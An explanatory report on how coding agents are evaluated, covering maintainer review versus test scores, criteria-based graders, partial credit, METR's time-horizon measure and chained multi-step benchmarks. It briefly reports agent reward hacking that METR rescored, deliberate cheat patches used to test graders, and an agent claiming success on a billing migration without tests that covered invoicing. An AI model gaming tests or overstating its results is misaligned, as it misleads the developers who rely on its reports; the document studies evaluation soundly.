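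Maintainers refused some patches mainly for poor code quality, and others because they broke other code or failed to resolve the issue. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests and many more whose only problem was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

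Test scores also rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rate. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer significant when the analysis includes only the leading model of each period. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the "roughly half" figure describes older agents and may be wrong for current ones.

### Graders that include a maintainer's standards

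Human review is too slow to repeat for every new model, so several benchmark builders have asked maintainers to write down their standards in advance.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers divided their criteria into *blockers*, which a change must meet to be merged, and non-blockers, such as readability. An attempt that fails any blocker scores zero.

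FrontierCode uses ordinary tests to check behaviour, the project's own commands to check formatting, and a language model to judge style. It limits the files and number of lines that a patch may change to keep it within scope. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, so it would catch the shop patch's test of 9 products. When a good solution uses different names from the reference, another model adapts the tests to fit it, which avoids some of the false rejections common on older benchmarks.

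One FrontierCode task shows how demanding a blocker can be. A C++ project wanted all its warnings to go through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is identical for now, but if the maintainers later change the function to write warnings to a file, each of these messages will be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the whole attempt scored zero.

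In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October, with 43% more blockers. It added "thoroughness" criteria for requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For example, if a request reports a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

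| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly, but the stricter criteria may not be the only reason. Its reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average. The harness also matters, since the models in that version ran in several different harnesses, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

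It is also doubtful that FrontierCode 2.0 still measures what a maintainer would merge. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because the reviewers found subtle faults in the merged code. Some human patches that maintainers accepted might therefore score zero. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, decided not to publish the original tasks, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the blockers are reasonable.

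ExpertCrowd-SWE, the set of 100 engineer-written tasks, has a more forgiving scoring rule. Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues explain that each grader has a list of weighted criteria. If an attempt fails a criterion marked as a blocker, its score is capped, for example at 60%. A few tasks also have *gates*, conditions such as leaving the project's existing tests alone, and an attempt that fails one scores zero. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

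The builders tested these graders with control patches, which included deliberate cheats for 30 tasks, lazy attempts for 42, and valid alternative solutions for 35. For most tasks, then, they did not use control patches to check that the grader accepts more than one valid solution.

Fewer than 1% of the marks on ExpertCrowd-SWE depend on a language model's opinion. Such opinions warrant caution. For *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, the same model rated each of 353 patches twice on a scale from 0 to 100, and its two ratings differed by more than 20 points for 41 of them. Experts reviewed those 41 patches and judged 29 incomplete. Their review also showed that at least 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests were incomplete.

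A cheaper approach is to have an agent write the criteria. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) has an agent read the project as it stood before the task and write a weighted list. The paper used benchmark test results to refine the agent's instructions, so its method is a questionable way to find what those tests miss.

### Partial credit and full completion

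The scoring rule can matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a grader for the shop task gives 60% of the marks for correct page counts and 10% each for stopping with an error when the page size is zero, adding a test that fails on the old code, leaving unrelated lines alone, and writing the changelog entry. The error criterion is a blocker, so a patch that fails it can score at most 50%. The table compares the third attempt with a better patch that lacks only the changelog entry.

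| Scoring rule | Third attempt | Only the changelog entry missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests alone, as on SWE-bench | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted criteria without blockers | 60% | 90% |
| Cap after a failed blocker, as on ExpertCrowd-SWE | 50% | 90% |
| Zero after a failed blocker, as on FrontierCode | 0% | 90% |
| Credit only for meeting every criterion | 0% | 0% |

Real results vary in the same way. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each ExpertCrowd-SWE task and reported both the average score, which includes partial credit, and the number of runs with full marks. Five of the models scored as follows:

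| Model | Average score | Runs with full marks | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 fully completes about a quarter of these tasks, although its average score is about two-thirds. Its average is higher than GPT-6 Astra's, though the difference could be due to chance, and it gets full marks at least once on more tasks. But Astra is more consistent, getting full marks every time on 15 tasks. Qwen has a slightly higher average than DeepSeek but fully completes only a third as many runs.

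On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model got full marks on all five runs. This is less bad than it sounds, because the builders chose tasks that current models find difficult, and an attempt can lose marks for a flaw that a maintainer would be happy to fix after merging. Blockers and gates lowered the score in only about 10% of runs. However, the builders excluded and repeated runs that hit the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5, and a user would probably count those runs as failures.

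Partial credit is still useful for comparing weaker models. If only full marks counted, four of the seven models would score between 1% and 4% and be hard to tell apart. With partial credit, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 40.0% and is clearly ahead of the other three.

The better measure for a developer depends on whether anyone will check the agent's work. If she plans to review and finish it herself, partial credit is a reasonable guide to how much work the agent has saved her, provided that the weights roughly match the effort involved. They may not, since a criterion worth 5% of the marks could take a day to meet. If nobody will check the work, she needs to know the share of jobs the agent finishes completely, and preferably the share it finishes every time it tries.

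### Disagreement, instructions and feedback

Reviewers disagree, so the refusal of a single patch may reflect the reviewer more than the patch. If reviewers refuse 32% of good patches and all bad ones, one refusal only about triples the odds that the patch is bad. But disagreement can't easily explain the gap that METR found over hundreds of patches, because the same reviewers judged the human patches under the same conditions. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, however, which would make the agents look worse by comparison.

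Maintainers' acceptance is an unreliable measure of quality too. *Merged, Not Measured* timed 30 merged fixes and found that 9 brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Written criteria hold every attempt to the same standard, but that standard reflects one person's preferences. Another maintainer might have accepted the split warnings in the C++ project and tidied them up later.

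A second objection is that agents break conventions because nobody told them the conventions, but this doesn't explain all the failures. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems it found, and it did little to optimise its agents in either study. But FrontierCode already includes the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style in the request, and the best model in June still scored only 51.8%. Some of those failures were ordinary bugs that no style guide would prevent.

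The guidelines for the C++ task covered how to format the code and where to put tests, but not warnings several lines long. Maintainers often don't think of a rule until someone breaks it. Adding the rule to the prompt afterward probably reduces repeated mistakes, but better prompts won't prevent many of the first ones.

The most serious objection is that these studies treat a rejection as final, when in ordinary work it starts a discussion. OpenAI points out that the human patches used as the standard often came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that its results show a basic limit on what the models can do.

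*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests, or 22%. It is hard to tell from this how much feedback agents need in practice, because most of the accepted work may have been good enough at the first attempt, or the reviewers may not have looked closely. The figure also excludes rejected pull requests.

Asking an agent to check its own work may not be an adequate substitute for a reviewer. In a small comparison in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude's patches solved 33 of 44 SWE-bench Verified tasks before review, 32 after Claude gave them an ordinary review, and 33 after it reviewed them with extra guidance. Tests still determined the score, so the reviews may have improved the code in ways the tests didn't measure.

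The developer with the broken billing service can try a round of feedback herself. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which grades agents on the tests they write, disables the code under test and requires the agent's tests to fail. She could do the same by disabling the code that sends invoices and rerunning the agent's tests. If they still pass, the agent reported success without good evidence from them that invoicing worked. She could then tell the agent this and ask for a test that covers invoices. If it writes one, finds the fault and repairs it, the model was able to do the job but needed a reviewer who knew what to ask for.

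## Task length as a measure of difficulty

A solve rate means little unless we know how hard the tasks were. An agent that completes 60% of tasks whose fixes run to 15 lines may complete almost none whose fixes run to 471 lines, and a developer cannot judge from either solve rate how large a job she can give the agent.

METR measures a task's difficulty by how much working time it takes a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates has since become one of the best-known sources of evidence about how fast AI is improving.

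### Timing people and testing agents

METR's tasks are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. In the version of the task set that METR used for most of 2026, they ranged from about a second to just under 30 hours of human work. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, one task of about 8 hours is to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor.

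METR measures a task's length by timing professionals it hires, who have about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas the ordinary average is 2.5.

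A task typically gets about four human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Agents then attempt every task several times, usually six or eight. METR's staff look for reward hacking and rescore the runs where they find it. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates each agent's success to task length.

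### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The curve gives the probability p that an agent completes a task:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Exp raises e, about 2.718, to a power. The base-2 logarithm, log2, goes up by one whenever a length doubles, so going from 5 to 10 minutes counts as the same increase as going from 5 to 10 hours. For each agent, METR chooses the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

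When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and p is one half. To find the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, set p to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/0.8 − 1, which is 1/4. Taking natural logarithms gives b(log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4, or about 1.386, and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b).

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on METR's chart in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's published figures imply a slope of about 0.41. Dividing 1.386 by 0.41 gives about 3.4, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours halved 3.4 times, or roughly 1 hour 10 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for any other length:

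| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It fails a fifth of the time on tasks a tenth as long as its horizon, and still succeeds fairly often on tasks twice as long as its horizon.

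### Horizons from one hour to 27

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025) used about 170 tasks to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

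METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Lower horizons for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

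By May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was so near the upper limit of METR's task set that METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore used new, harder tasks for METR's update of 20 November. It reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on these.

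### Common misreadings

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people reposting the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, but the definition of the chart's measure doesn't support that conclusion.

The hours in a 27-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent that runs all night may be stuck on something a person could do in ten minutes.

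The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR regards a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

Time horizons can be far shorter outside software. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee is about two minutes. Task length can also fail to predict success within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid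 freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success, although jobs that take engineers longer should pay more. Kwa writes that he still can't explain this result.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted horizons to mathematical programming puzzles. It also tried a differently shaped curve, which ranked the models in much the same order. It concluded that a horizon is a compact summary of results on one benchmark, and that the formula doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

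Tasks of equal length evidently differ in ways that make some reliably easy for a given agent and others reliably hard, even at the agent's horizon, where its average success rate is 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time, succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If attempts at a task were independent and METR's curve gave the right probability for each, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

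### Whose hours the horizon counts

The people METR times are skilled, but they are new to each project. A software engineer who has maintained a program for years knows its layout and why the code looks as it does, and may finish in a fraction of the time. METR therefore compares its 2-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in 2 hours, and expects its timings to overstate how long an expert would need in their own job. Horizons would be shorter if they were based on the times of people who know the code.

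METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This has the opposite effect, lowering the estimated horizons, because if someone gives up after six hours, the task would probably have taken that person longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

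The timings also vary a good deal by chance. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimated that four in five individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and four in five expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR overestimated, so an agent that completes them looks stronger than it is.

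Barry estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating the trend back to zero noise. This method reduces Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and he could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

ErnestScribbler considered what would happen if METR's timings were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. Horizons would then shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours, depending on whose completion times are used.

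Critics have found larger gaps when they compare the chart with everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. The 80% horizons he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. Messiness probably explains part of it, and staff's familiarity with their own code may explain more. But he extrapolated his figures for the chart from another capability index instead of using METR's measurements, and the 80% horizon is the less reliable of METR's two horizons. The comparison is a good reason not to read the horizon as hours of an employee's day, but the ratios are too unreliable to use for converting between the two.

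### Where human time stops predicting difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks with *item-response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. A task that only the strongest agents complete gets a high difficulty estimate, whatever its length. Nguyen and Fithian then related difficulty to human time with a *spline*, a curve whose slope can vary along its length.

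Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but difficulty rose very little between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task was barely harder for an agent than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's curves did on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same, so the new curves change the earlier part of the trend more than they change current estimates.

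The ability scores from their analysis, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore accurately show how able the models are, even where its labels, in minutes and hours, are misleading.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, because a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. This objection applies only partly to time horizons, since ten hours of human work is twice as much as five. But a model with twice the horizon is not twice as capable in any other sense, and Kwa points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate.

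### Easy tasks and the shape of the curve

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, which a few failures on easy tasks can distort. The fitting method penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives an agent a 99.9% chance of completing a trivial task and the agent fails, the penalty is three times what it would be at 90%. So when a strong agent fails a few short tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon.

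To show that better results can lower a model's 50% horizon, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

The distortion is visible in Opus 4.6's results. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* (2026), a critique of METR's evaluation, reports that the model had a 94% success rate on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, where the fitted curve predicts between 81% and 91%. Barry tried several other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version in which all models share one slope best predicted success on unseen tasks.

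A developer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised might prefer a 99% horizon. The formula gives about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, but that number is close to meaningless. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If bad tests made 2% of the tasks impossible, no agent could reach 99%, and METR would have to put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Such faults affected far more than 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even after engineers had screened it.

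### Too few long tasks

Most of the 228 tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 reveal little about a leading model. Opus 4.6 completed 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, so adding another 82 like them would hardly have improved the estimate of its horizon. The informative tasks are those it completes only some of the time, which for this model are tasks that take people many hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

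Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A handful of tasks can change the estimate substantially. When Barry left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions and solutions, the horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks for contamination found no sign that the model had memorised them.

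Forecasts by Cotra, who works at METR, show how hard it was to interpret such a noisy number. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she called that far too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast. However, the November tasks are new and harder, so the figure may not be comparable with earlier ones, and the older 12-hour figure may have been too high.

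More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost over a million dollars. METR's staff, replying to the critique of their evaluation, named two other obstacles. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is not self-contained, and agents had partly mastered one new set of long tasks, MirrorCode, while its builders were still developing it.

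Cotra doubts that the idea of a very long task is coherent. One person has to debug a failing test, because each action depends on the last. A month-long project can be split among several people working at once, and a year-long one almost always should be. She compares such projects to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks. If she is right, one person's working time is a poor measure of difficulty for such long projects. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested instead using the calendar time that a large team would need.

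### Why the trend is firmer than the numbers

ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the horizons can shift by a factor of 2.3. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon is also 2.3 times too long, so the whole line on the chart moves up and its slope stays the same.

An error that affects only long tasks changes the slope, but not by much over a long period. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 100,000 in length, or about 17 doublings, and an error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings. The same kind of error matters far more over a single year. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the best horizon rose from about 1 hour to 12 hours, which means it doubled 3.6 times, or once every 3.3 months. If METR had overestimated the length of its long tasks by a factor of two, the horizon would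 actually have doubled 2.6 times, or once every 4.6 months.

Nobody has ruled out this kind of error, because METR estimated the lengths of most long tasks without timing anyone. The error could also run in the opposite direction if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, whose faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this.

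There is solid evidence that the length of well-specified software tasks the best agents can handle has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months over the first six years. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that this finding also holds under other curve shapes. Growth has very probably been faster since 2024, because even the slower estimate of the recent doubling time, 4.6 months, is well under seven, though the exact pace is less certain. The speed-up may also be narrower than it looks, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

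Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one, even though comparisons between models are more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest. The comparisons are more precise because all the models attempt the same tasks, so their estimates share some of the same errors.

Forecasts are even less reliable. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four growth curves that matched the existing data about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future. Even with simple exponential growth, the range of possible dates is wide. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Agents would reach that length around September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, and around June 2028 if it doubles every seven. Both dates assume that human time keeps tracking difficulty at lengths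 where METR has little data, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become flat or steep again at those lengths.

### The length of the billing migration

The developer whose agent broke the invoices can use task length to judge how surprising the failure was. Suppose she could do the migration herself in 6 hours, but a good engineer who had never seen the billing service would need 18. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, so she should use 18 hours when reading the curve. An agent with Opus 4.6's curve would then have a 44% chance of success. Using her own time would wrongly give 60%. Failure was more likely than success, so it needs no special explanation. If the agent had failed at a 15-minute job, with a predicted success rate of 91%, she would have had more reason to suspect the request or the tools.

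But she shouldn't expect a rerun to succeed 44% of the time. Suppose the agent's results at this length divide as GPT-5's did, with a third of tasks that it always completes, a third that it always fails and a third that it completes half the time. Its first attempt fails on half of all tasks, and two-thirds of those failures are on tasks that it always fails, so a second attempt after a failure succeeds only one time in six. Both figures assume a request as complete as METR's. If she forgot to mention the program that depends on the old service's address, the agent's chances were lower.

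## Chains of steps in which each builds on the last

In a *chain* of tasks, an agent gets a series of requests for the same codebase, submits its work after each one, and starts the next from the code it left behind. It has to make design decisions before it knows what later requests will involve, and any fault it misses stays in the code it builds on. A single long task can take just as many hours, but the agent gets only one request, knows the whole goal from the start, and can rework any part of its solution before submitting it.

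In a simple example from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the first request is for a tool that searches Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent has to rewrite much of its program both times if it wrote Python's rules into every function, but only has to add to it if it kept those rules separate.

The billing migration could easily be such a chain. If the company's framework is several releases behind, the agent may have to upgrade it one release at a time, and a small mistake in the first upgrade could stay hidden until the last.

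### The design of Multi-step SWE

Multi-step SWE, which Zeng and colleagues published in November 2026, contains 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task has 5 to 15 steps, with a median of 8. Each step is a substantial request with its own hidden tests and a time limit of 2 to 4 hours, and most steps also retest behaviour from earlier ones. An agent that fails a step continues to the next and may repair the fault there, but it solves the task only if it passes every step.

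The tasks fall into four families. The solve rates in the table are for all nine tested models together.

| Family | What each step asks for | Example | Tasks | Average steps | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Make another group of functions faster without changing their output | The cryptography library BoringSSL | 18 | 6.3 | 15.0% |
| Migration | Move an old application to the next release of its framework or language | A web application, from Rails 4.0 to 8.1 | 13 | 8.5 | 13.9% |
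| Feature implementation | Add what a later release of a real project added | A client for the Tor privacy network | 18 | 10.8 | 5.1% |
| Version upgrade | Build a system, then change it to follow each new version of a standard | A Lua interpreter, from Lua 5.1 to 5.5 | 20 | 7.8 | 2.9% |

Each model attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of steps but solving 18.5% of tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.7 came last, passing 13.9% of steps and solving 1.4% of tasks. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

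The number of steps doesn't explain the differences between families, since migration tasks have more steps on average than version upgrades, yet agents solved them almost five times as often. The starting point may matter more. Every optimisation and migration task begins with an existing codebase, whereas every version upgrade and most feature tasks begin with little or no code. Starting with so little can make the first step very large. For example, the reference solution for the first step of the PHP interpreter task is about 37,000 lines long.

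Many runs also went wrong too early for accumulated errors to be the cause. Averaged over all models, only 34.9% of runs were still on track (had passed every step so far) in the first fifth of a task, and 9.0% were in the last fifth. For every model, this share fell most between the first and second fifths.

### The compounding calculation

If each step passed or failed independently, an agent that passes a fraction q of its steps would solve an n-step task with probability qⁿ. For Opus 5.5 on an eight-step task, that is 0.568⁸, or about 1%. Shorter tasks are more likely to be solved, so averaging over the actual lengths of all 69 tasks gives about 2%. The observed rate is 18.5%, about nine times as high.

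The steps are clearly not independent. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a pass and only 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Passes therefore cluster in the same runs, and a run with many passes is much more likely to be perfect than the simple formula implies.

These two rates do not account for all the successes. The models passed about 41% of steps near the start of a task. If they had then passed each later step at the 70.2% rate for steps that follow a pass, they would have solved about 4.5% of tasks, but they solved 8.7% on average. The remaining gap probably comes from differences between tasks and between models, because a strong agent on a task that suits it passes far more than 70.2% of its steps.

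The figures of 70.2% and 14.1% in Multi-step SWE do not prove that early mistakes ruin later steps, because a similar pattern can appear when no errors carry over. Suppose a benchmark has eight-step tasks in which no step affects any other, and an agent has a 90% chance of passing each step in the easy half of the tasks and a 10% chance in the hard half. It passes 50% of steps overall, so the simple formula predicts that it solves 0.4% of tasks. It actually solves 43% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or about 22% overall. It also passes 82% of the steps that follow a pass and 18% of those that follow a failure.

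Retesting adds to the problem, since one unrepaired fault can cause several later steps to fail even if the agent does their new work perfectly. Later steps may also be harder in themselves. In one task, agents write a program that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and update it through 14 versions of Ethereum's rules. Of 36 runs, 11 passed the eleventh step, 6 the twelfth, 3 the thirteenth and 6 the last. The last three steps introduce difficult cryptography, so agents might have struggled with them even with a perfect codebase. Three runs passed the last step after failing the thirteenth, which suggests that the thirteenth is unusually hard.

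To tell whether failures come from inherited errors or from harder steps, Zeng and colleagues would have to rerun each step starting from a correct solution to all the earlier ones. They leave this to future work.

A chain also magnifies the effect of faults in the grader. If 5% of steps had tests that wrongly rejected an agent's correct solution, the agent would fail about a third of eight-step tasks even if all its work were correct (1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34). Zeng and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every step and had engineers review every task twice, but they acknowledge that some tests may still reject valid work. Such faults would be hardest to notice in the 38 unsolved tasks.

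### Starting each step from correct code

Three other benchmarks include the comparison that Multi-step SWE lacks.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents scored over 80% when each goal started from the correct codebase, but at most 38.03% when they built on their own code. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) did the same with SWE-STEPS, a dataset of chains of 3 to 11 pull requests. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 26 tasks with 227 rounds of requests.

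| Benchmark and measure | Model | From correct code | From the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Milestone, score on the scikit-learn project | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.2% | 21.1% |
| SWE-STEPS, share of 80 pull requests completed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| SWE-STEPS, share of 80 pull requests completed | GPT-5.2 | 56.3% | 48.8% |
| EvoCode-Bench, rounds passed | Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% (best of four attempts) |

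The scikit-learn project had the largest fall in SWE-Milestone, and the scoring rule makes such falls look dramatic. A goal's score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which is low if either is low. *Recall* is the share of the new tests that the agent makes pass. *Precision* is (f + 1)/(f + b + 1), where f is the number of new tests it makes pass and b is the number of old tests that fail. The average goal has 17 new tests and over 6,000 old ones. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but one bad import breaks 100 old ones, its precision is 15% and its score is 26%. If it does not repair the import, its scores on later goals are lower too.

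As the work progressed, agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate but broke existing behaviour faster than they repaired it.

In SWE-STEPS, GPT-5.2's fall is six pull requests, which could be chance. Sonnet 4.5's fall of 18 is harder to dismiss, but faulty code may not be the only cause. When agents built on their own code, they also kept the conversation from earlier requests. Shastry and colleagues used a model to classify Sonnet 4.5's failures, and it attributed 20 of 45 to the agent working on an earlier request. In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in how the data library pandas reads nested data. It mistook leftover test output from a previous request for its task and rebuilt the earlier feature. A fresh conversation would prevent that mistake without a reset to correct code.

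Shastry and colleagues also gave agents every requirement at the start, in one document. Sonnet 4.5 completed almost the same number of pull requests (36, compared with 35), and GPT-5.2 completed fewer (30, compared with 39), so being unable to plan for later requirements was probably not the agents' main difficulty.

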